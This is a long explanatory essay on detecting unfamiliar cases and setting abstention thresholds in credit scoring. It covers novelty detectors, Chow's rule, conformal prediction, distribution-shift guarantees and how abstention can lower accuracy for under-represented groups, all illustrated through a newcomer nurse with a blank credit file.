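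The *density ratio*, p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), separates unfamiliar cases from familiar ones. Calculating it requires a sample of unfamiliar people. A lender may have one in the application forms of newcomers it refused, since the ratio doesn't depend on whether they would have repaid. A common method trains a second model to tell old training records from recent applications. If the two samples are the same size and this model gives probability q that a record is recent, the estimated density ratio of recent to old is q/(1 − q). The method can't help with the first few applicants of a new kind, because the second model has too few examples of them.

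### What works on tables of personal records

Much of the research on detectors uses images, and some methods transfer to tables better than others.

| Method | What it needs | Use on tables of personal records |
|---|---|---|
| Range and missing-data checks | The range and share of blanks in each field | Made for tables |
| Convex hull | All training records | Better as a report of distance and direction than as an alarm |
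| Nearest neighbours | All training records | Good, after rescaling |
| Mahalanobis distance | Averages and covariances | Good for numerical fields, awkward for categories |
| MSP and energy | The model's outputs | Developed mainly for image and text classifiers, and often poor on tables |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained models | Usable, but blind to errors the models share |
| Density model | A model of the training records | Good for very strange records |
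| Density ratio | Training records and a sample of unfamiliar ones | Good for groups that have already applied |

In an early test on medical records, *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) found that almost none of the uncertainty measures they tried gave convincing results on realistic groups of unfamiliar patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, later compared 24 detectors on two databases of intensive-care patients. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar record gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

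Patients from the other database were fairly easy to spot. With one simple network trained on MIMIC-IV, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.99, but MSP scored 0.13, far worse than guessing, because the network was more confident about patients from the other database than about patients like those it was trained on. A network of this type extends its last trend indefinitely, so its confidence can keep growing as the input gets less like the training data.

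Unfamiliar patients from the same database were much harder to detect. When the familiar group consisted of patients over 70, no detector scored above 0.57 at recognising younger ones. For ethnicity, the best score was 0.61. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that the groups' records may overlap a great deal. That is only partly reassuring, because two people with similar records can have different prospects, and a detector that uses only the records cannot detect that difference. The study also excluded every patient with missing values in the fields it used, so it did not test cases like the nurse's.

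Wu, Hao and colleagues (*CCD*, November 2026) found a different fault while studying tabular foundation models, which read a table of labelled examples and make predictions for new rows without further training. They tested detectors on 14 tables in which every test row came from a person, place or period absent from the examples. The detectors were supposed to flag rows whose correct label was new and accept rows where only the source was new. Of the 14 detectors compared, 13 rated rows with familiar labels as stranger when they came from new sources than when they came from known ones. In one table of gesture recordings, the model's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar people, and it was less confident about familiar gestures made by new people (0.51) than about new gestures (0.76).

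The usual test hides this because researchers split a table at random, which puts the same people on both sides of the split. On six of the tables, random splits raised the AUROC of all eight detectors tested by 5 to 16 points out of 100.

Wu and colleagues designed their detectors to find new labels while tolerating new kinds of people. A lender has a somewhat different problem. The nurse will either repay or default, and neither label is new, but the lender wants to detect a new kind of person. Their method would still help, because every applicant is new in some way and a detector that flags all of them is useless. They remove one group from the examples, score it against the remaining groups, and so learn what novelty scores ordinary newcomers get. With this correction, their detector averaged 0.82 across the 14 tables, compared with 0.74 for nearest neighbours and 0.57 for MSP. A lender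 could leave out one region or one year of borrowers at a time. Because it knows how those borrowers' loans turned out, it could also check whether high novelty scores went with bad predictions.

A person with a sparse record may not be an unfamiliar case, because sparse records are unfamiliar only to a model trained without them. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports on a credit model that ranked borrowers with little credit history almost as well as borrowers in general. It scored 0.840 for the first group and 0.869 overall, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. A third of the people in that test had little credit history, so such borrowers were probably well represented in the training data too.

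The evidence on tabular data should improve. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides over 2,400 datasets for testing outlier detection, compared with 57 in the previous standard collection. But an outlier is an unusual record, and a familiar population can easily contain one, so good results on these datasets won't show that a detector can recognise a new population.

### Whether detectors measure the right thing

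Li and colleagues think confidence scores and feature distances measure the wrong thing, which is a more basic problem than weak methods or poor tests. A confidence score measures how clearly one of the known labels fits, and a feature distance measures how unusual the network's internal representation is. Neither measures whether the case comes from a different population, so either can give the wrong answer to that question.

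In their simplest demonstration, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. When used to separate dogs from the three known classes, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

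One could reply that a cleverer distance would have done better. To test this, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a classifier that they trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, with the correct answers supplied. No real detector has this advantage. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. With the largest network they tried, which had learned from images on an internet scale, it still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect score. They call this error irreducible, because the features no longer contain the information. (The oracle could draw only straight boundaries, so a more flexible one might have recovered some of it.)

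Irrelevant features caused a second part of the error. When Li and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from only the most informative directions in the feature space, its AUROC rose by over 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

The popular remedies did not solve the problem. Ensembles and similar methods measure uncertainty about which model is right, which shrinks as familiar data accumulate. In one experiment, more training data made detection of unfamiliar cases worse. Adding a "none of the above" class worked only when the examples in it resembled what came later. A network given cups and skyscrapers as its "other" examples could recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which were too similar to the porcupines it was trained to recognise.

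Later work on images qualifies the argument without overturning it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had included a class from the training data in its "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some poor results come from errors in the test. The paper presents its finding as complementary to that of Li and colleagues. On another new benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), every detector for ordinary image classifiers accepted most of the unfamiliar images when set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors on 56 image models and found that over 20% of the variation in performance came from the interaction between the particular detector and model. A lender therefore can't assume that the best detector in a published comparison will work on its own model.

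Half of the objection is much weaker for tables, because a detector can read the original record, including any information the model has discarded. Wu and colleagues' results support this. MSP scored below 0.24 on four of their tables, but nearest-neighbour distance on the original fields scored above 0.8 on three of those four. The other half still applies, since a lender can't tell which fields will matter for people it has never encountered. And no distance measure can use a fact that isn't in the record, such as the nurse's loans abroad.

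### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar people are rare. Suppose 100 of a lender's 10,000 applicants are unfamiliar. A detector that flags 90% of them and 5% of the other 9,900 will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

In general, if a share π of applicants are unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of correct alarms is

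πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

If 10% of applicants were unfamiliar, 67% of the same detector's alarms would be right. If the share of unfamiliar applicants stayed at 1% but the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, 48% of alarms would be right. AUROC doesn't show any of this, because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar people are.

A 90% catch rate is also optimistic. Li and colleagues tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image models. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar images, the detectors missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At those rates, the lender would catch fewer than 40 of its 100 unfamiliar applicants, and over 92% of its alarms would be false. Someone has to review each alarm, and reviewers may stop looking closely if nearly all of them are false.

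There is a strong argument for running the exact checks first, because a marker for a blank credit history almost always shows correctly whether the history is blank. The lender can then use the statistical detectors only on records that pass, with a stricter threshold.

### When nobody can inspect the training data

Most of these methods require the training records, or at least a summary of them. An employer or lender that uses a commercial language model has neither, but it can still measure some things from outside the model.

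One option is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a poorly supported answer may vary from one run to the next. The software groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy across the groups. If five runs on the nurse's file produce three recommendations to lend and two to refuse, the entropy is 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two options. Five identical answers give 0. But identical answers can reflect prejudice as easily as good evidence. A model that always treats a blank history as a bad sign would refuse the nurse every time.

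The lender can also ask the model how confident it is. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models can largely predict whether they will answer a factual question correctly. But the model could not have learned whether the nurse will repay. A stated confidence of 80% is meaningful only if about 80% of the predictions given that figure have come true. The lender can check this for ordinary borrowers, but it has no outcomes for people like the nurse.

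Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs of familiarity directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for "known entities" becomes active and suppresses that circuit, so the model answers. For the unknown name "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays on and the model declines. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model quite consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

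Anthropic found that the mechanism can also misfire on its own. When a model recognises a person's name but has no other information about them, the name's familiarity can be enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then invents an answer.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between familiarity and knowledge in four small Polish language models. He asked each model five times about each of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. In every model, internal activity before the first word of the answer separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet the largest model answered correctly all five times for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest did so for none. Agreement across the five answers was worse than internal activity at identifying invented names (AUROC 0.71 to 0.83) but better at telling right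 answers from wrong ones. The models almost never acted on the internal signal, refusing twice and hedging once in 2,520 answers about athletes.

Recognising an applicant's name is almost irrelevant to judging a loan application. Almost no applicant is famous, so a detector based on names would flag nearly everyone, including borrowers with ordinary two-year credit files. It would also pass some people it should flag. If the nurse were called Michael Jordan, the name might look familiar, but the model would still have no evidence about how newcomers with blank credit files repay their loans. Even for the real Michael Jordan, detailed knowledge of his career would be a poor basis for a credit score. The lender needs to know whether the model has learned anything reliable about how borrowers with files like this one repay. Neither Anthropic nor Brzezinka looked for an internal signal of that.

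## Setting the point at which the evaluator abstains

A novelty score measures how unusual the nurse's file is, but the lender still has to decide when its software should withhold a prediction. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes such a system as a *selective predictor*, made up of a model that makes a prediction for every record and a selection rule that determines whether the software releases that prediction or abstains. The usual selection rule computes a confidence for each record and releases the prediction if the confidence reaches a threshold.

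### Trading coverage against error

*Coverage* is the share of cases the evaluator scores, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and normally raises selective accuracy. Suppose a lender sorts 1,000 past applicants by the model's confidence. The 500 most confident predictions include 10 errors, the next 300 include 30, and the last 200 include 60. Scoring everybody gives an error rate of 10%, scoring the top 800 gives 5%, and scoring only the top 500 gives 2%. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate at every level of coverage.

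Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, plotted the error rate of image classifiers against the share of images they labelled. One network got about 6.5% of small photographs wrong when it had to label all of them, but under 1% when it labelled only the 79% it was most confident about. They also compared two measures of confidence on a harder collection. When 60% of the images were labelled, the error rate was 10% with one measure and more than 20% with the other.

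The curve therefore depends on how well the confidence measure ranks the cases. A perfect ranking would have put all 100 of the lender's errors at the bottom, so the lender could have scored the other 900 people without a mistake. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) traces the gap between real curves and this ideal to five sources of error, and explains why recalibration alone can't fix a bad ranking. Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to match observed frequencies, which usually leaves the order of the cases unchanged. The lender's model makes a ranking error when it is more confident about the nurse than about the borrower with ten on-time payments.

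A lender can choose its point on the curve in three ways. It can put a cost on abstaining and minimise the total cost, cap the error rate and score as many people as possible, or fix the coverage and minimise errors. Franc and colleagues proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which abstains when the expected cost of the best available prediction is above a threshold, so the lender can start from whichever figure it knows. If its reviewers can handle only so many files, it can use the method in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which looks for the two thresholds that give the most correct decisions within a fixed review budget.

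### Chow's rule

The version with explicit losses is *Chow's rule*, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The software calculates the expected loss from each possible decision and chooses the decision with the lowest, unless abstaining has a lower loss, in which case it abstains.

Suppose approving someone who defaults causes a loss of 4 units, and refusing someone who would have repaid causes a loss of 3, including what the applicant loses. If the software abstains, a human reviews the file, which causes a loss of 1, including the reviewer's remaining errors. Let p be the probability of repayment.

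| Decision | Cost if the applicant would repay | Cost if the applicant would default | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 4 | 4(1 − p) |
| Refuse | 3 | 0 | 3p |
| Abstain, then human review | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Approving costs no more than a review when 4(1 − p) ≤ 1, or p ≥ 0.75. Refusing costs no more than a review when 3p ≤ 1, or p ≤ 1/3. The software abstains between these values. It would approve the borrower with 24 on-time payments, whose p is 0.97, at an expected cost of 0.12. For the borrower whose p is 0.65, approval would cost 1.40 and refusal 1.95, both more than a review, so a human should look at the file.

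The software only has to determine which of the three zones the probability is in, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point for the simpler case where both errors are equally bad.

The middle zone shrinks as reviews become more expensive. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the same three zones for medical decisions and shows that the middle one disappears when the cost of a review exceeds a certain level. With the lender's figures, that level is 12/7, or about 1.71, because even the most doubtful applicant, at p = 4/7, then costs no more to decide automatically than to review.

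The figure for wrongful refusal matters just as much, and lenders have a reason to set it low. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) uses a credit-scoring scheme in which the cost of refusing a good customer is the lender's lost profit, adjusted for what it could expect from lending the money to somebody else. The scheme leaves out the applicant's loss. If a lender bore 1 of the 3 units and ignored the other 2, refusal would never cost it more than a review. Its software would then approve or refuse every applicant without sending any files to a human.

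The cost of a review also depends on how good the reviewer is. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a formula for this. A review is worth its cost if

q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the probability that the automatic decision is correct, r is the reviewer's remaining error rate, c is the cost of the reviewer's time and L is the cost of an error. Take an approval, with L = 4. If the reviewer's time costs 0.6 and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.75, as before. If the reviewer is wrong 25% of the time, it falls to 0.60. A reviewer who has never handled a foreign repayment history may well be nearer the second figure, so a single cost of 1 for every file is a simplification.

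### What the rule does with the nurse

The nurse's score is 0.20, so refusal has an expected loss of 0.6. That is less than the loss from a review, so under the rule the evaluator refuses the nurse without one.

Refusal is the right decision for the second applicant at 0.20, whose record matches those of 1,000 past borrowers. But if 85% of newcomers like the nurse would repay, refusing the nurse costs 2.55 on average, against 1 for a review and 0.60 for an approval. The rule then selects the most costly of the three options because its only input is the probability in doubt. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, note that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice. The errors are small enough to tolerate for most applicants, but the nurse's probability has no data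 to support it.

Expected costs take account of the lender's doubt only if p is an average over everything the lender thinks possible. Suppose the lender puts a chance w on 0.85 being the right figure for the nurse and 1 − w on 0.20. The average is 0.20 + 0.65w, which passes one third once w is slightly more than one in five. The lender could therefore believe that the model is probably right about the nurse and still have good reason to order a review. But the model's output doesn't include w, so w has to come from something other than the model.

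In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) distinguish two reasons to abstain. *Ambiguity rejection* applies to cases near the boundary between two outcomes, while *novelty rejection* applies to cases that are unlikely under the training distribution. Chow's rule handles only ambiguity, and the nurse's 0.20 isn't ambiguous.

A rule for ambiguous cases might also catch novel ones, if models tended to make uncertain predictions about them. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested this with models that predict the properties of molecules, using test molecules whose core structures appeared nowhere in the training data. In one task, the model abstained on the 10% of molecules with the widest prediction ranges. Molecules whose nearest known neighbours had conflicting values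 for the property were 1.73 times as common in that group as usual, while the most novel molecules were only 1.25 times as common. Yet errors in this task were more closely associated with novelty than with conflicting values among neighbours. In a second task, the reverse was true.

Two other results support the same conclusion. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) found that across 18 tables of data, the width of a model's predicted range indicated large errors fairly well (AUROC 0.72) but was worse than guessing at identifying ranges that missed the true value (0.38). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines models that interpret geospatial images. As the images became more degraded, the benefit of abstaining on the least confident 10% fell to zero, and abstaining made the most overconfident models perform worse.

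The lender should therefore run the missing-data check and the novelty detector before applying Chow's rule, and use the cost table only for applicants who pass both.

The cost table can also help set the novelty threshold. When the lender leaves out one region's borrowers to test its detector, it can work out what the automatic decisions about them would have cost on average at each level of novelty. A review is worthwhile from the level where that average passes 1. This works only for kinds of novelty that resemble the difference between regions.

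It isn't clear how much a statistical novelty test adds. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news item. Its system kept novelty out of the confidence score, because some unusual inputs were easy and some familiar-looking ones got confident wrong answers. Instead, it applied a stricter confidence threshold to any input that didn't resemble a known source, which changed the results very little. The missing-data check catches the nurse's case with or without a novelty test.

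### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

People often find it hard to agree on how bad an error is compared with an abstention. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of a self-driving car, somebody would have to weigh a crash against an unnecessary handover to the driver. They instead set a maximum error rate and find a threshold that meets it.

1. The developers set aside past cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on.
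2. They sort these cases by the model's confidence and pick a candidate threshold.
3. They count the errors among the cases above it and calculate the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with that count.
4. If this upper bound is below the target, they try a lower threshold, which would score more people. If not, they try a higher one.

Suppose the lender wants to be 95% sure that the error rate is under 5%, and tests a single threshold. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 59 cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So 59 correct predictions out of 59 are enough. The lender needs more cases if it finds any errors or tests several thresholds.

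With this method, an image-labelling network answered almost 60% of the images it was given. Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee, with 99.9% certainty, that its top five guesses would include the right label for 98% of the images it answered.

The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the cases set aside. If the lender's 59 test cases all had two-year credit files, they provide no evidence about the nurse, no matter how many predictions were right. The guarantee also covers only the average over everyone the evaluator scores, not any one person.

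Saeed and colleagues measured what happens when the assumption fails. They set thresholds by a similar method, with a target error rate of 10%, and ran 27 tests on data that differed from the calibration data. The error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of the tests when they used a confidence score trained to predict mistakes, and in 5 to 15 when they used the model's highest probability. They state that no guarantee is possible for changes that the calibration data don't include.

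### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* offers a slightly different guarantee. It outputs a set of possible outcomes that will contain the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, but a bad model will produce large, uninformative sets. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version for numerical predictions, and the version for a loan is similar.

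The lender sets aside n borrowers with known outcomes and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened, so a surprising outcome gets a high score. For a 90% guarantee, the lender sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 borrowers, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.70, the software includes every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30 for a new applicant.

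The borrower at 0.65 has a 35% chance of default. Both probabilities are above 0.30, so the set contains both "repay" and "default", and the software abstains. The nurse's set contains only "default", because the 0.20 chance of repayment is below 0.30. Conformal prediction therefore makes the nurse's unsupported score look like a firm answer with a guarantee.

The guarantee requires the new applicant and the calibration borrowers to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. This is false for the nurse, because every calibration borrower has a two-year file.

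Even for familiar applicants, the 90% doesn't apply to the decisions the software makes alone. A set with both outcomes can't be wrong, so all the misses are among people whose set has one outcome. If 40% of applicants get both outcomes and 10% of all sets miss, one in six of the automatic decisions is wrong. This may partly explain why conformal sets exceeded the error target in 9 to 14 of Saeed and colleagues' 27 tests.

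Srivastava and Kassetty's results on molecules show that the choice of calibration data can matter. In the first task, with a target of 90%, the ranges contained the true value 84% of the time when the researchers calibrated the model on molecules with familiar core structures, and 90% of the time when they used molecules with new core structures. In the second task, the prediction sets met the target with either kind of calibration data. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, the worst possible shortfall grows in proportion to the size of the shift when the shift is small. When the shift is large, the limit on the shortfall reaches 100%, so it no longer guarantees any coverage.

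Calibrating on newcomers would help the lender too, but it has no repayment outcomes for them.

### Why no such guarantee covers one unfamiliar person

Most applicants would want a guarantee about themselves rather than an average. Barber and colleagues use the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%.

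Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that without assumptions about the data, a guarantee for each individual requires predicted ranges that are infinitely wide on average. The data contain nobody with exactly this person's record, so people with that record might behave differently from everyone with similar records. For a loan, the counterpart of an infinitely wide range is a set that usually contains both outcomes, which amounts to abstaining.

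Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee that holds for every group above a certain size. They proved that any method providing it is essentially no better than the crude approach of requiring far more certainty about everybody. To guarantee 90% for every group that makes up at least 1% of applicants, the lender would need sets about as large as those for a 99.9% guarantee over all applicants. Most sets would then contain both outcomes, and the software would abstain on almost everyone.

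The impossibility proof concerns records that practically never repeat. A blank file with a steady job can repeat, so the lender could define "employed newcomers with no credit file" as a group and calibrate on them separately. This is valid, but it requires group members whose outcomes are known, and the minimum number is easy to calculate.

For a 90% guarantee with n members, the lender needs the score in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as its threshold. With eight members, that would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, so the method has to treat the threshold as infinite and include both outcomes for everybody. A finite threshold needs at least nine members, and with exactly nine it is the largest score. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 members and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99, but the lender has no data on any members.

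A guarantee based on nine members is valid but weak, because the 90% is an average over all the groups of nine the lender might have drawn. If no two scores are equal, the chance that a particular group of nine produces a true rate below 80% is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns of the same problem and proposes a modified guarantee that stays informative for small samples.

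Another remedy is to use data from other groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) calibrates separately for social groups of 32 to 355 people and pulls each group's threshold towards the overall one, more strongly for smaller groups. This makes the thresholds more stable, but an empty group would receive the same overall threshold that was unjustified for the nurse. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) allows for subgroups that the developers specify in advance, with looser bounds for smaller subgroups.

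### Guarantees when new cases can be anything

A different line of theory makes no assumption about how new cases relate to old ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gave its first general guarantees, using a method that needs a batch of new records but not their outcomes.

The software first fits a rule to the old cases. It then searches for a second rule that agrees with the first on the old cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. The old data can't show which rule is right, so the software abstains wherever they disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. The software then makes few errors on the new cases and rarely abstains on people who resemble the old ones.

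Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, added a fixed cost of abstaining, as in Chow's rule. If an error costs 1 and abstaining costs α, the average cost per case is at most

αD + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

D measures how far the new cases differ from the old, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap, n is the number of training cases, and d measures the complexity of the family of rules. If α is 0.25, 1% of applicants are of a kind absent from the training data, n is 10,000 and d is 3, the first term is 0.0025, which is the penalty for abstaining on the 1%. The second is about 0.0089, which is the usual loss from learning from limited data. If all the new applicants were of an unknown kind, D would be 1 and the first term would equal the penalty for abstaining on everybody. The guarantee holds for unfamiliar people because the software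 can decline to score them.

This generality depends on the strict assumption that the same rule connects records to outcomes before and after the change. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats that has to recognise paintings of cats. The images look different, but the correct label is the same. The nurse's file violates this assumption if the software enters the blank history as zero payments, because a zero then no longer means missed payments.

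A separate field for "history was blank" can fix this. Everyone in the training data has the same value in that field, so the data fit a rule that refuses people with blank histories and a rule that approves them equally well. The two rules disagree about the nurse, so Kalai and Kanade's method would abstain.

Loans also break a second assumption, that some rule in the family predicts every outcome correctly. Of two borrowers with identical records, one can repay and the other default. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in a setting where the best rule is wrong about a share η of cases, nobody can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions much below √η. If η is 4%, that is on the order of 20%. Kalai and Kanade's version for numerical predictions allows for chance in individual outcomes, but it requires the average outcome to be a linear function of the record.

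Three papers from 2026 extend the theory but don't remove these limits. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* gives a new algorithm for the same problem. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* uses simpler systems that accept or reject whole regions of the data to build one that abstains case by case. *Learning When to Stop* applies the idea to sequences of actions, and notes that any guarantee under arbitrary change must either assume some structure or allow abstention in some cases.

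Goldwasser and colleagues warn that, in decisions about people, abstentions that fall mostly on one group can also do harm. Where the training data leave out part of the population, they therefore advise developers to collect more varied data or, in some cases, not to use machine learning at all.

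## Why abstaining can harm under-represented groups

Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstention can harm people who get no score. It can also harm a group through the scores the evaluator still gives, and the average over all applicants can hide this harm.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 loan applicants, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The lender's software then abstains on the 140 decisions with the lowest confidence.

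| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong before abstention | 810 and 90 | 60 and 40 | 870 and 130 |
| Right and wrong among the withheld | 40 and 60 | 30 and 10 | 70 and 70 |
| Right and wrong among the rest | 770 and 30 | 30 and 30 | 800 and 60 |
| Accuracy before | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Accuracy after | 96% | 50% | 93% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by six points, but three in four of the withheld decisions about minority applicants were right, and the remaining decisions about them are no better than a coin flip. The lender would probably conclude from the overall gain that abstention works. A loan officer might trust the remaining decisions more than before, assuming that the software has removed the doubtful ones.

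### The evidence from five datasets

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models were known to take shortcuts. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Most of the blond people are women, so a model can do well by relying on gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

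The researchers divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and the shortcut, so that blond men formed one group. The models never received these group labels. The researchers then raised the confidence threshold and recorded each group's accuracy as coverage fell. They got similar results whether they measured confidence by the model's highest probability or by Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model several times with random parts switched off and treats a wide spread of answers as low confidence.

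Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model abstained more, but the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention, did much less well. On CelebA its accuracy fell, because the model was more likely to be wrong about these people when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence bears on another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

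Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets. In one of these, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a benchmark that keeps the same number of right and wrong decisions but picks them without regard to group. In the lender's case, the benchmark would keep 800 of the 870 right decisions and 60 of the 130 wrong ones. The minority's share would be about 55 right and 18 wrong, an accuracy of 75% instead of 50%. For the groups with the lowest accuracy, the models' actual abstentions did worse than this benchmark.

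The researchers chose these datasets because they contain shortcuts, and they altered the X-ray collection to strengthen its shortcut. The results therefore show what can happen when a model relies on a shortcut, not how often this happens. The nurse's lender has such a model. In its training data, a low payment count always meant missed payments, so newcomers who would repay are in the same position as the blond men.

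### Why the starting accuracy matters so much

To explain the pattern, Jones and colleagues use the *margin*. If a decision is right, its margin is the model's confidence, and if it is wrong, its margin is minus the confidence. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin. With a threshold of τ, the software abstains on every margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the share of a group's margins below m, the accuracy on the rest is

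A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ)).

Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 but different centres, and the threshold is 1.

| Centre of the group's margins | Accuracy before | Share abstained on | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 48% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 67% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 67% | 32% |

On each curve, correct decisions lie above zero and errors below it, with confidence increasing away from zero. Abstention removes the decisions near zero and leaves the confident ones. These are almost all correct if the curve's centre is well above zero, but mostly wrong if the centre is below zero.

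Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, accuracy rises with the confidence threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower. These are the distributions whose cumulative distribution function has a logarithm that is concave below the mean. The worst group on CelebA started below 50%.

Accuracy on the lender's minority started at 60% and still fell, so the group's margins can't follow a distribution of this kind and must include an unusually large number of confident errors. In two of the real datasets, the worst group's margins had a milder version of this lopsided shape, and its accuracy rose and then fell as the model abstained more. A lender therefore can't assume that abstention is safe for a group just because the model is right about most of its members.

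Another of their results shows how hard it is to match the benchmark. Abstention first removes the decisions with margins close to zero. For the worst group to do at least as well as under the benchmark, its density of such margins must be higher than everyone else's by at least the same factor as its error rate is. In the lender's case, the error rates are 40% for minority applicants and 10% for the majority, so the software would have to start by abstaining on minority applicants at four or more times the majority's rate. Protecting the accuracy of a group's scores can therefore mean that far fewer of its members get a score.

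### A test for when abstention stops helping

Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives a condition that doesn't depend on the shape of the margins. Raising the confidence threshold drops a band of decisions, and accuracy on the remaining decisions falls if the dropped band was more accurate than they are. So accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the decisions above it taken together.

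A lender can check this on past cases, but it has to check each group. In the example, the withheld decisions were right 50% of the time overall and the remaining ones 93%, so the model passes. Among minority applicants the figures were 75% and 50%, so it fails. (Doku did not study demographic groups.)

Doku's experiments suggest that the condition tends to hold when the doubt comes from missing data and to fail when the world has changed. One experiment predicted film ratings and measured confidence by the number of earlier ratings available. For users who were absent from the training data, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.06 to 1.01 stars. When the model was tested on ratings made after those in its training data, dropping a tenth cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035. A count of old ratings can't show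 that somebody's taste has changed. Recalculating the thresholds from recent data didn't help, but measuring confidence by the disagreement among five models worked better. The evidence on change comes mainly from this one dataset.

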